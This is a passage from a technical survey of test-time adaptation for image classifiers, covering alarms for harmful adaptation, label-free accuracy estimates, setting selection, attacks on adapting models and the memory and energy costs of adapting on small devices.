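where U is an upper limit on the source model's error rate and ε is the tolerance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the error probabilities allowed for the two limits. The experiments allowed 17.5% for L_t and 2.5% for U, so an operator using these settings would accept up to a one in five chance of retraining unnecessarily.

#### Detection delays

Schirmer and colleagues tested the alarm with Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT. On ImageNet images with the strongest Gaussian noise, it sounded within 25 batches of 32 images for every method. It also detected a real shift in school portraits taken over several decades. It did not sound on clean images or on satellite images for which the error rate rose but remained within the tolerance.

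When the noise increased gradually, Tent kept the error acceptable for longer. An alarm that used labels sounded first, and the label-free alarm sounded soon after. Schirmer and colleagues caution that this lag may still be too long where late detection does much more harm than a false alarm.

The researchers also made Tent collapse by setting a very high learning rate. The network soon assigned every image to one class, and the alarm sounded shortly afterwards. The labelled images help here because the method can use them to recalibrate its threshold when the model's confidence has become unreliable. With two methods that adapt only the last layer, the alarm failed under severe shifts until the researchers replaced u with the distance between an image's features and the nearest class prototype.

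The running average causes a further delay, which grows with the length of the deployment. Suppose the limit is 30% and a model averages 20% error over 10,000 batches, then collapses and gets every image wrong. The average passes 30% only after another 1,429 batches, or about 46,000 images, even if every label is known. An operator could restart the average regularly, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

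#### An assumption that needs labels to check

The limit on false alarms depends on the assumption about flagged predictions, and an operator can check that assumption only with labels from the new conditions. Schirmer and colleagues, who had such labels, found that the assumption held for adapted models in nearly every test, apart from slight violations early in some streams. It failed throughout for the unadapted model under the strongest noise, because the method recalibrates the threshold only when the model changes. An operator who labelled a random sample to check the assumption could use the same labels to measure accuracy directly.

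### Alarms on correlated data

The guarantee also requires independent data. Schirmer and colleagues shuffled their test images, but consecutive frames from a camera are not independent. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *The Premise Is the Problem* that dependence can badly affect a related alarm. They studied forecasting, where the true values arrive later, and monitored the same forecast errors that guided the adaptation. Their test assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

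Each forecast covered 96 time steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 true values. In simulations where nothing changed, the alarm sounded in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when forecasts shared no true values, as the theory allows, but in 58 or 59 when they did share them. On real data, the errors of unadapted models also set off the alarm in all 45 runs, so the problem can occur without adaptation.

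Han and colleagues also compared monitoring the adapted model with monitoring the unadapted one. After a lasting change in the data, the adapted model adjusted within 96 steps, and its errors no longer showed the change clearly. The unadapted model's errors remained 14 to 17 times their usual level. A detector using those errors raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs, and in none of the runs without a change. The same detector never raised an alarm when it used the adapted model's errors. Running the unadapted model alongside the adapted one can therefore show that conditions have changed, but not whether the adaptation is harmful.

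Responding to an alarm can also do damage. On weather data, resetting part of the adaptation method's internal state after an alarm made the forecasts diverge for two of the three forecasting models.

### AETTA

Lee and colleagues' method, AETTA, estimates accuracy without labelled images. It classifies each batch with the full adapted network and with ten copies altered by dropout, which sets randomly chosen outputs inside the network to zero. It then measures how often the copies disagree with the full network.

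This disagreement equals the error rate, on average, if the network and its copies behave like independent draws and their votes are calibrated. For example, suppose that for a certain kind of image, 80% of copies answer "deer" and 20% "boar", and that 80% of these images show deer and the rest show boar. Two copies then disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and a single copy is wrong with the same probability.

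A collapsing network breaks this link. If 99% of copies answer "deer" when only 60% of the images show deer, they disagree about 2% of the time but are wrong about 40% of the time. AETTA corrects for this by checking whether the predictions have narrowed to a few classes:

estimated error = (E_avg/E_max)^(−3) × disagreement

E_avg is the entropy of the class probabilities after averaging over the batch and the copies, and E_max is its highest possible value. If E_avg is half of E_max, the correction multiplies the disagreement by 8, so a disagreement of 5% gives an estimated error of 40%. As with adaptive resets, a long run of one class can distort this check, making the estimated accuracy too low.

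The table shows the average error, in percentage points, of several accuracy estimates while six adaptation methods each ran through the 15 corruptions in sequence.

| Estimate | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 15.27 | 40.71 | 19.71 |
| Accuracy on labelled original images | 14.04 | 22.32 | 26.15 |
| AETTA | 6.00 | 5.74 | 9.24 |

With errors of 6 to 9 points, an accuracy estimate can reveal a collapse but not a fall from 95% to 90%. AETTA's estimate was off by 19 points for one adaptation method on ImageNet-C. *The Entropy Enigma* (2024) takes a related approach and estimates accuracy from the predictions that flip to another class, using a conversion fitted on other datasets.

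Lee and colleagues reset a network to the source model when their last five accuracy estimates were lower than the five before, or when estimated accuracy fell below a fixed minimum such as 20%. This raised accuracy by an average of 11.7 points across the six methods, compared with 8.7 points for resets at the exact moment the corruption changed. The resets mainly helped the methods that are prone to collapse, Tent (a gain of 36.8 points) and EATA (48.6 points). Accuracy fell by 5 to 6 points for three of the other four methods.

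### Prediction fragmentation

An average over many inputs can hide harm to individual ones. In *Should This Case Be Adapted?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied networks that outline organs on medical scans and adapt to each scan for a few steps before returning to the source model. On 230 heart scans from a different make of scanner, adaptation left the average Dice score (overlap with the correct outline, where 1 is perfect) unchanged but lowered the score on 58.7% of the scans. The confidence interval for the average implies a standard deviation of only about 0.01, so most of the changes were small.

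The proposed warning sign is fragmentation, measured by comparing the outlines before and after adaptation and counting the separate regions formed by the pixels that changed. Many scattered regions suggest instability rather than a single, coherent revision. The researchers measured harm as the share of the changed area that lay in regions where the adapted outline had more errors than the original. The number of regions had a rank correlation of 0.50 to 0.60 with this share on heart scans, prostate scans and street scenes. Prediction entropy had a correlation of only 0.03 on the heart scans and 0.12 on the prostate scans.

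After one adaptation step, a router uses this sign to sort each scan into one of three groups. It measures how much the outline has changed by the number of changed regions or their total area. It restores the source model's outline for scans in the most doubtful group and allows limited adaptation for the others. The table compares the router with adapting for a fixed number of steps.

| Method | Heart: Dice | Heart: harmful share | Prostate: Dice | Prostate: harmful share |
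|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.849 | 0 | 0.738 | 0 |
| One step | Not given | 0.242 | 0.752 | 0.242 |
| Three steps | 0.850 | 0.129 | 0.751 | 0.171 |
| Router | 0.849 | 0.013 | 0.739 | 0.099 |

On the heart scans, the router reduced the share of scans made worse from 58.7% to 20.0%, but its Dice score was the same as with no adaptation, which makes none worse. On the prostate scans, adaptation did help, but the router lost nearly all of the gain. These results are better evidence that fragmentation is a sign of local errors than that the router improves accuracy.

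Like every other signal in the comparison, fragmentation also failed to predict whether a scan's overall Dice score would fall. On street scenes, fragmentation's correlation with harm became slightly negative (−0.15) when adaptation was more aggressive. The router makes each decision without labels, but Wang, Li and colleagues chose its thresholds using a separate labelled set and made four design choices while looking at evaluation data.

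### Choosing settings without labels

An operator could prevent some of this harm by choosing a safe learning rate, but finding one normally requires labels too. Boudiaf and colleagues tuned Tent on each of 12 kinds of stream and then used the same settings on the others. In the worst case, accuracy fell 66 points below the unadapted model's.

In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) measured how much reported gains depend on using labels to choose settings. They ran several adaptation methods with 8 or 16 combinations of settings, then selected among the combinations with and without the test labels. The table shows the accuracy of the selected combinations.

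| How the settings were chosen | Tent, CIFAR-100-C | Tent, ImageNet-C | EATA, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 53.55% | 17.97% | 17.97% |
| All test labels | 60.16% | 31.37% | 35.98% |
| 100 random test labels | 59.17% | 30.29% | 32.25% |
| Accuracy on original data | 59.93% | 27.98% | 28.87% |
| Best settings on another benchmark | 59.56% | 31.08% | 14.60% |
| Most consistent predictions | 59.56% | 29.79% | 23.39% |
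| Lowest entropy | 5.32% | 1.52% | 1.96% |

EATA gained 18 points on ImageNet-C when its settings were chosen using all the test labels. It gained 11 when they were chosen by accuracy on the original data, and lost 3 with the best settings from another benchmark. EATA ranked second among the methods when settings were chosen with labels, but Tent did better than it under four of the five label-free rules. Tent's gains depended less on the rule, except when settings were chosen for lowest entropy. That rule selected collapsed networks, because Tent and EATA already minimise entropy and a collapsed network has very low entropy.

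Cygert and colleagues had better results with measures that the adaptation method doesn't optimise. For Tent and EATA, they suggest checking whether a network gives the same answer for altered versions of an image. Settings chosen this way usually came within a few points of the best ones, but the check was less reliable on harder streams. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) describes entropy and consistency as unstable guides for medical scans, whose performance varies between hospitals.

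Settings that work on a short stream can also fail on a long one. When Cygert and colleagues repeated CIFAR-100-C ten times, Tent reached 60.36% accuracy with the best settings but only 28.68% with settings from another benchmark. Sójka and colleagues used labels to tune CoTTA's learning rate on a long ImageNet-C stream, but the tuned rate did worse than the default on other data. Some methods may be less sensitive. Lim and colleagues found that small changes to their method's settings made a negligible difference to accuracy at every level of CCC.

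Choosing settings using 100 labelled images usually brought accuracy to within about one percentage point of the best settings. The operator also has to run every candidate setting on the same images, which is easier on a server with recorded data than on the device.

#### Agreement between adapted models

Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, give a more hopeful result. They adapted many networks with different settings and compared their accuracy in the original and the new conditions. The results lay close to a line

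Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + b

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The rate at which pairs of networks agree with each other followed nearly the same line. Agreement needs no labels, so an operator can use it to find a and b, and then calculate the new accuracy from the original one. With a = 0.75 and b = 0, for example, a network that is right on 95% of the original data should be right on about 89% of the new data.

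The relationship was much weaker before adaptation. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, the estimates were wrong by 11.99 points for unadapted networks and 2.34 points for networks adapted with Tent. Kim and colleagues explain that adaptation simplifies the shift, so that each class's features differ from the original ones mainly in scale. Theory predicts a linear relationship under that condition.

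Choosing settings in this way gave accuracy within one percentage point of the best on CIFAR-10-C. Kim and colleagues use labelled data from the original conditions, so their result is compatible with Cygert and colleagues' finding that only rules using some labelled data worked consistently. A device supplied without its training data can't apply the method, and an operator can't confirm that the linear relationship still holds under a new kind of shift.

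### Attacks on adapting models

An attacker who sends a manipulated image to a fixed network can change only the prediction for that image. If the network adapts, the image can also affect the normalisation statistics and parameters used for other people's images. Wu, Jia and colleagues demonstrated this with six adaptation methods in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023). On ImageNet-C, an attacker who controlled 5% of a batch could make the network give a chosen wrong answer for someone else's unaltered image in more than 92% of attempts.

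The experiments assumed a powerful attacker, such as an insider who knows the model's parameters and can read the other images in the batch. The attacker didn't need the training data and, in most experiments, didn't need to know which adaptation method was in use. The attack still worked when the manipulated images had to look harmless enough to pass manual inspection.

An attacker may want to lower overall accuracy or to change one important prediction while leaving the others correct. Monitoring average error could detect the first attack but would almost certainly miss the second, because one wrong answer in a batch of 200 raises the error rate by only half a percentage point.

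*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) examines a more realistic setting, in which the attacker and ordinary users send inputs to the same online model. It measures the damage by the error rate on the ordinary users' inputs. The harm can outlast a single batch because the model keeps its updates.

Wu and colleagues made the attack less effective by combining adversarial training with measures that make the normalisation statistics harder to influence. One measure mixes the batch's statistics with those from training, although this also weakens the correction for a real shift, as in the earlier sensor example. Another treats the later layers differently, because the attack affects their statistics most.

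*MedBN* (2024) replaces the mean with the median. Suppose a channel's response is near 0 for 19 images and 20 for one manipulated image. The mean rises to 1, but the median stays near 0. Dust affects every image, so the median still reflects the change that adaptation is meant to correct. The test is demanding because *MedBN* mainly considers an attacker who knows the network, the defence and the correct labels of the images in the batch.

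The danger is greatest when a batch mixes images from different users, as it might in an online service. The service could adapt a separate copy of the network for each user, so that an attacker's images affected only the attacker's own predictions, but each copy would have fewer images to learn from.

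## What adaptation costs on a remote device

Devices that lack labelled data often also have limited energy, computing power and memory. A method that runs easily on a server may be too slow on a rover or a wildlife camera, or may not fit in its memory.

### Three devices in 2022

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured these costs on their three AugMix-trained networks, one of which, ResNet-18, also had perceptual adversarial training. They ran each network unadapted, with new normalisation statistics, and with entropy minimisation (one Tent step per batch). The batches contained 50, 100 or 200 images from CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity. For comparison, they included MobileNet-V2, which suits low-power devices but had no robust training.

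| Network | Size | Multiplications per image | Scale and shift parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 9 MB | 0.33 billion | 5,408 |
| ResNet-18 | 86 MB | 0.56 billion | 7,808 |
| ResNeXt | 26 MB | 1.08 billion | 25,216 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 9 MB | 0.096 billion | 34,112 |

The devices were an Ultra96-V2 board with 2 GB of memory, a Raspberry Pi 4 with 8 GB, and an Nvidia Jetson Xavier NX, whose processor and small GPU share 8 GB. The Ultra96 also has a programmable chip that could speed up the work, but the researchers used only its ordinary processor.

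Wide-ResNet with batches of 50 and new statistics gave the best balance of error, time and energy. The table shows the network's average error, and the time and energy each device needed to classify one batch and adapt to it.

| | No adaptation | New statistics | Entropy minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 18.26% | 15.21% | 12.37% |
| Ultra96-V2 | 3.58 s, 4.47 J | 3.95 s, 4.93 J | 13.35 s, 14.35 J |
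| Raspberry Pi 4 | 2.04 s, 5.04 J | 2.59 s, 5.95 J | 7.97 s, 19.12 J |
| Xavier NX (GPU) | 0.10 s, 1.02 J | 0.31 s, 2.96 J | 0.82 s, 7.96 J |

(The paper also gives 2.4 seconds for the unadapted network on the Raspberry Pi.)

Calculating new statistics added less than 30% to the time on the two slower devices but tripled it on the GPU, apparently because the GPU speeds up ordinary layers much more than it speeds up this calculation. The extra 213 milliseconds per batch could still make the device miss a tight deadline.

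Whether the energy matters depends on how many images the device processes. At 10,000 images a day, entropy minimisation on the GPU would use about 1,600 joules, or 0.44 watt-hours, in under three minutes of computing. With video at 30 frames a second, it would use about 115 watt-hours a day, compared with 15 for the unadapted network.

The lowest error, 10.15%, came from ResNeXt with entropy minimisation and batches of 200. The GPU ran out of memory, so this setup had to run on the Xavier's main processor, where each batch took 70 seconds. That is about 21 times as long per image as Wide-ResNet took with entropy minimisation on the GPU, and the error was only 2.2 percentage points lower.

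#### MobileNet

MobileNet misclassified 81.2% of the images without adaptation and 28.1% with entropy minimisation and batches of 200. The adapted robust networks had errors of 10 to 13%. Even without adaptation, Wide-ResNet did better than the adapted MobileNet, so adaptation did not make up for the missing robust training. MobileNet also has a different design from the other networks, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from training. But robust training adds no work for the device after deployment, which is a good reason to do it first and add adaptation if the device has the resources.

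MobileNet was also slower to adapt. On the Xavier's GPU, it classified 50 images in 0.07 seconds without adaptation, faster than Wide-ResNet. It took 0.58 seconds when updating its normalisation statistics and 1.63 seconds with entropy minimisation, about twice as long as Wide-ResNet. MobileNet needs few multiplications but has many normalisation channels to update, so a network chosen for fast prediction may be a poor choice for adaptation.

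### Why backpropagation needs so much memory

Tent changes less than 1% of a network's parameters, so it might seem to need little extra memory. The memory goes on intermediate results. If x' is a standardised response, x'' = γx' + β and L is the loss, the gradients for one channel are

∂L/∂γ = Σ x' ∂L/∂x''

∂L/∂β = Σ ∂L/∂x''

where the sums run over every position in every image of the batch. The device can calculate ∂L/∂x'' only by working backwards from the predictions, so it has to keep every x' until then. During ordinary prediction, it can discard a layer's responses as soon as later layers no longer need them.

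Suppose a layer has 64 channels, each with a grid of 32 by 32 responses. For a batch of 100 images, the stored responses take up

32 × 32 × 64 × 100 × 4 bytes ≈ 26 MB

while the layer's 128 scale and shift parameters take up 512 bytes. A network with dozens of such layers can need gigabytes.

ResNeXt takes up 26 MB, but the record of calculations needed for backpropagation took 3.12 GB with batches of 100 and 5.1 GB with batches of 200. Neither fits in the Ultra96 board's 2 GB of memory. The board could recompute the statistics at every batch size, which needs no backward pass.

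The penalty can be smaller. Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh (2025), in *BoTTA*, found that SHOT, which uses backpropagation, needed only 8% more peak memory on a Raspberry Pi than the unadapted network. The figure depends on the network, the batch size and what the measurement includes.

The simplest way to save memory is to use a smaller batch. *EmbodiTTA* (2025) describes the batch size for backpropagation as the main memory constraint in its tests on an 8 GB Jetson Orin Nano. However, smaller batches give less reliable statistics.

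### SURGEON

Ma, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SURGEON*, reduce memory by storing only some of the responses. They estimate that stored responses can account for more than 80% of the memory used in adaptation. Their method handles each batch as follows:

1. A trial pass on a small part of the batch measures the average size of the gradients in each layer and the memory its responses need.
2. Each layer receives an importance score I, which is high if its gradients are large and its responses take up little memory.
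3. The network makes its predictions with all the responses, but stores only some of them for the backward pass. The share it discards in layer i is 1 − I_i/I_max, where I_max is the highest score of any layer.
4. The backward pass uses the remaining responses to update the parameters.

If the most important layer scores 0.8 and another scores 0.2, the method keeps all the responses in the first and discards 75% of those in the second. This makes the gradients less exact but doesn't affect the current predictions.

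The table shows results for a ResNeXt running on a Jetson Xavier NX, tested on CIFAR-100-C in batches of eight. The memory figures count only stored responses. The last row is a version of SURGEON that updates only the batch-normalisation layers.

| Method | Error | Memory | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statistics | 44.0% | 8.0 MB | 25.4 ms |
| Tent | 41.9% | 109.0 MB | 65.6 ms |
| CoTTA | 37.5% | 216.0 MB | 522.6 ms |
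| SURGEON | 37.8% | 22.4 MB | 117.4 ms |
| SURGEON, normalisation layers only | 37.9% | 19.9 MB | 78.8 ms |

SURGEON came within 0.3 points of CoTTA's error with about a tenth of the memory. It used much less memory than Tent but took longer, mainly because it updates every layer rather than only the normalisation layers. On ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50, a version that updates only the normalisation layers had the same error as Tent (55.2%) and cut the memory from 2,714 to 912 MB. That is still more than four times the 196 MB needed to re-estimate the normalisation statistics alone, which gave an error of 60.5%.

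### Adaptation with forward passes only

Other methods avoid the backward pass. Niu and colleagues divide them into those that search for better parameters without gradients and those that directly correct statistics, inputs or outputs.

A search can estimate the gradient by trial. It shifts the parameters φ by a small amount δ along a random direction z, then by the same amount the opposite way, and compares the losses:

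S = [L(φ + δz) − L(φ − δz)]/(2δ)

φ ← φ − ηSz

where η is the learning rate. This takes two forward passes and little more memory than prediction, but the estimate is noisy. If the true gradient is (2, 0) and z is (1, 1), S is about 2 and the estimated gradient is (2, 2), so the second parameter moves for no reason. Such errors cancel over many random directions, but a search over thousands of parameters can take a very long time.

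Researchers therefore search over fewer numbers. *FOZO* (2026) uses random shifts to adjust a small set of learned prompts, which are extra inputs to a vision transformer. It describes FOA, an earlier method that adjusts such prompts with an evolutionary algorithm.

#### Quantised networks

Many small devices run quantised networks, which store parameters and responses as integers with few bits. The rounding saves memory, but it makes backpropagation difficult and can make a shift more harmful. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (Cha, Kwon and Lee, 2026) reports that a vision transformer classified 55.6% of ImageNet-C images correctly at full precision but only 28.4% with 3-bit numbers.

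Their method, QuAR, corrects responses just before the network rounds them. For each channel in the last four of the network's 12 blocks, it compares a running mean and standard deviation, μ_t and σ_t, with the values μ_s and σ_s from the original conditions. It then replaces a response x with

x̂ = ½x + ½[(x − μ_t)σ_s/σ_t + μ_s]

For the dusty channel described earlier, with μ_s = 10, σ_s = 2, μ_t = 6 and σ_t = 1, a response of 7 becomes 9.5. A full correction would restore it to 12, but full corrections gave slightly lower accuracy overall. However, QuAR fully corrects the features that enter the final classifier.

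The table shows results for a 6-bit network and batches of 64, measured on a desktop GPU. SPA takes more computation because it uses three forward passes and a backward pass.

| Method | Accuracy | Peak memory | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 47.68% | 1.6 GB | 6.0 ms |
| Tent | 50.05% | 9.2 GB | 11.3 ms |
| EATA | 52.79% | 9.2 GB | 11.4 ms |
| QuAR | 54.35% | 1.6 GB | 6.6 ms |
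| SPA | 59.14% | 23.5 GB | 31.2 ms |

QuAR is nearly five points less accurate than SPA but needs almost no extra memory. On an 8 GB Jetson Orin Nano, none of the methods that use backpropagation could process a batch of 64, though Tent and EATA fitted in memory with batches of 16.

When Cha and colleagues corrected the first four blocks instead of the last four, accuracy fell to 32.12%, well below that of the unadapted network. They have not yet tested QuAR in software that calculates entirely with integers, as a finished product might. Even after adaptation, the 6-bit network was slightly less accurate than the unadapted full-precision network, so a device with enough memory might gain as much by avoiding heavy quantisation.

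*CoDA* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for an 8-bit ResNet-50 on a Jetson Orin Nano. Its method reached 36.68% accuracy in 7.06 seconds, while using new statistics reached 31.87% in 5.84 seconds.

### FORGE

Microcontrollers have far less memory than any of these devices, often less than a megabyte. To save work, developers usually merge each batch-normalisation layer into the convolution before it, a step called folding. If W is the convolution's weights, the merged layer has weights and an offset of

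W' = Wγ/σ and b' = β − μγ/σ

Folding leaves the predictions unchanged, but the layer no longer has separate statistics to update. In tests reported in *FORGE* (Rehan, Ali and colleagues, 2026), updating the statistics raised accuracy by 20.1 points before folding but was impossible afterwards.

FORGE restores this form of adaptation with two stored numbers per channel. In the original conditions, a folded channel has a mean of β and a standard deviation of |γ|. FORGE keeps those values, tracks the current mean m and standard deviation s of the channel's output y, and calculates

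ŷ = |γ|(y − m)/s + β

In the dusty channel, with γ = 1.5 and β = 0.5, the familiar pattern produces −1.75 after folding, and the outputs now have a mean of −2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.75. FORGE converts −1.75 back to 2, the value the pattern produced before dust affected the channel.

On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, FORGE raised the accuracy of a small 8-bit network from 50.4% to 71.3%. Tent gained about four points more, but only on the full-precision version of the network before folding. On an ESP32-S3 microcontroller, FORGE increased the energy per image from 121.7 to 130.0 millijoules (6.8%) and the time from 286 to 308 milliseconds. It added about 12 KB of data. Correcting only three of the 21 layers kept 93% of the benefit and took less than 2 KB.

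The microcontroller doesn't necessarily use less energy per image than a larger device. Wide-ResNet with new statistics used about 59 millijoules per image on the Xavier's GPU, less than half as much as FORGE's network on the microcontroller, although the networks and the measurements differ. The microcontroller's advantage is its lower power draw, about 0.4 watts while working, compared with nearly 10 for the Xavier.

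FORGE slightly lowered accuracy on bright and JPEG-compressed images. To prevent such losses, Rehan and colleagues ran the network with and without adaptation at the start of each stream and kept the adaptation only if it raised average confidence. This check avoided every loss and preserved the overall gain with ten classes, but with 200 classes it rejected adaptation on all 15 corruptions, missing an average gain of 11 points.

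### Sharing adapted models between devices

A device that can't afford backpropagation may be able to use the results from one that can. Mitsuzumi, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-device Collaborative Test-time Adaptation with Zeroth-order Optimization and Model Merging*, let stronger devices adapt to their own conditions and send the resulting parameters to a server. A weaker device then combines these models:

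θ = θ₀ + Σ w_m(θ_m − θ₀)

Here θ₀ are the source model's parameters, θ_m are those of adapted model m, and w_m is that model's weight. The method uses a separate weight for each group of parameters. The device uses the random shifts described above to search for weights that lower the entropy on its own images. This is much easier than searching over all the parameters, and the server makes it easier still by removing small changes and combining similar ones.

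For each of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, the researchers combined models that had adapted to the other 14. The table shows the average error. CoLA is an earlier method that chooses the weights by comparing image features, without a search.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 82.0% | 60.2% |
| New statistics | 68.6% | 60.2% |
| CoLA | 61.3% | 57.8% |
| Search over weights | 59.4% | 54.3% |

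New statistics have no effect on the transformer because it has no batch normalisation. Combining the models without a search already reduced its error to 55.4%, so most of the gain came from the other devices' adaptation. The search adds at least two forward passes per batch, and Mitsuzumi and colleagues acknowledge that it is still less accurate than backpropagation.

Sharing also uses the radio link. If 14 devices shared only the scale and shift parameters of the Wide-ResNet from 2022, the weaker device would receive about 300 KB before compression. That is practical for many networks of cameras, but a lone rover has no other devices to learn from.

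### Waiting for images and missing deadlines

Even a fast method needs images from the new conditions. A batch of 50 takes 1.7 seconds to fill at 30 frames a second, 7 minutes at 10,000 images a day, and 5 days at 10 images a day. Until the batch is full, the device can wait or classify images with its old parameters.

Methods that learn from the network's predictions may need many more images. Danilowski and colleagues adapted networks on a limited set of images, then left the networks fixed. They argued that some devices can adapt only occasionally, such as sleep trackers, which collect useful data once a night. On images with strong Gaussian noise, Tent did not improve accuracy with 512 images or fewer. SHOT raised accuracy from 26.89% to 37.05% with 128 images, and to about 74% with 8,192. A camera that takes ten pictures a day would need about two weeks to collect 128 images and more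 than two years to collect 8,192.

Large batches can also be too demanding for a very small computer. *LeanTTA* (2025) reports that methods that use large batches crashed a Raspberry Pi Zero 2W with two of the networks tested. When they didn't crash, they could take seconds or tens of seconds per image.

Methods that process images one at a time don't need to wait for a batch, but some still rely on many earlier images. QuAR was almost as accurate with single images (54.27%) as with batches of 64. FORGE also works with single images, but its running statistics then average over roughly 640 of them, or 64 days of pictures at ten a day. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Latent Subspace Coefficients Search*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapt to each image separately, so they need no earlier images. Their method tries several corrections to the image's features, only along a few directions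 found beforehand in data from the original conditions, and keeps the one with the lowest prediction entropy. They ran it with a vision transformer on a Raspberry Pi 5.

If images arrive faster than the device can process them, slow adaptation can reduce overall accuracy. *Tempora* scores a method under strict deadlines by multiplying the share of batches it processes in time by its accuracy on those batches. Suppose a Raspberry Pi 4 receives 50 images every 2.6 seconds and runs the Wide-ResNet from 2022. With new statistics, it can just keep up and classifies 85% of all the images correctly. Entropy minimisation takes 7.97 seconds per batch, so the device processes only about a third of the batches and classifies 29% of all the images correctly, compared with 82% without adaptation. In *Tempora*'s tests, the method that was usually the most accurate without time limits scored lower than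 another method in 211 of 240 comparisons with time limits.

A device can save time by adapting only when conditions change. *Subspace Optimization for Backpropagation-Free Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) presents PACE, a forward-only method that stops adapting once its search has settled and starts again when it detects a shift. Between shifts, the network runs at nearly its normal speed. But if PACE misses a shift, the device will keep applying corrections meant for the previous conditions.
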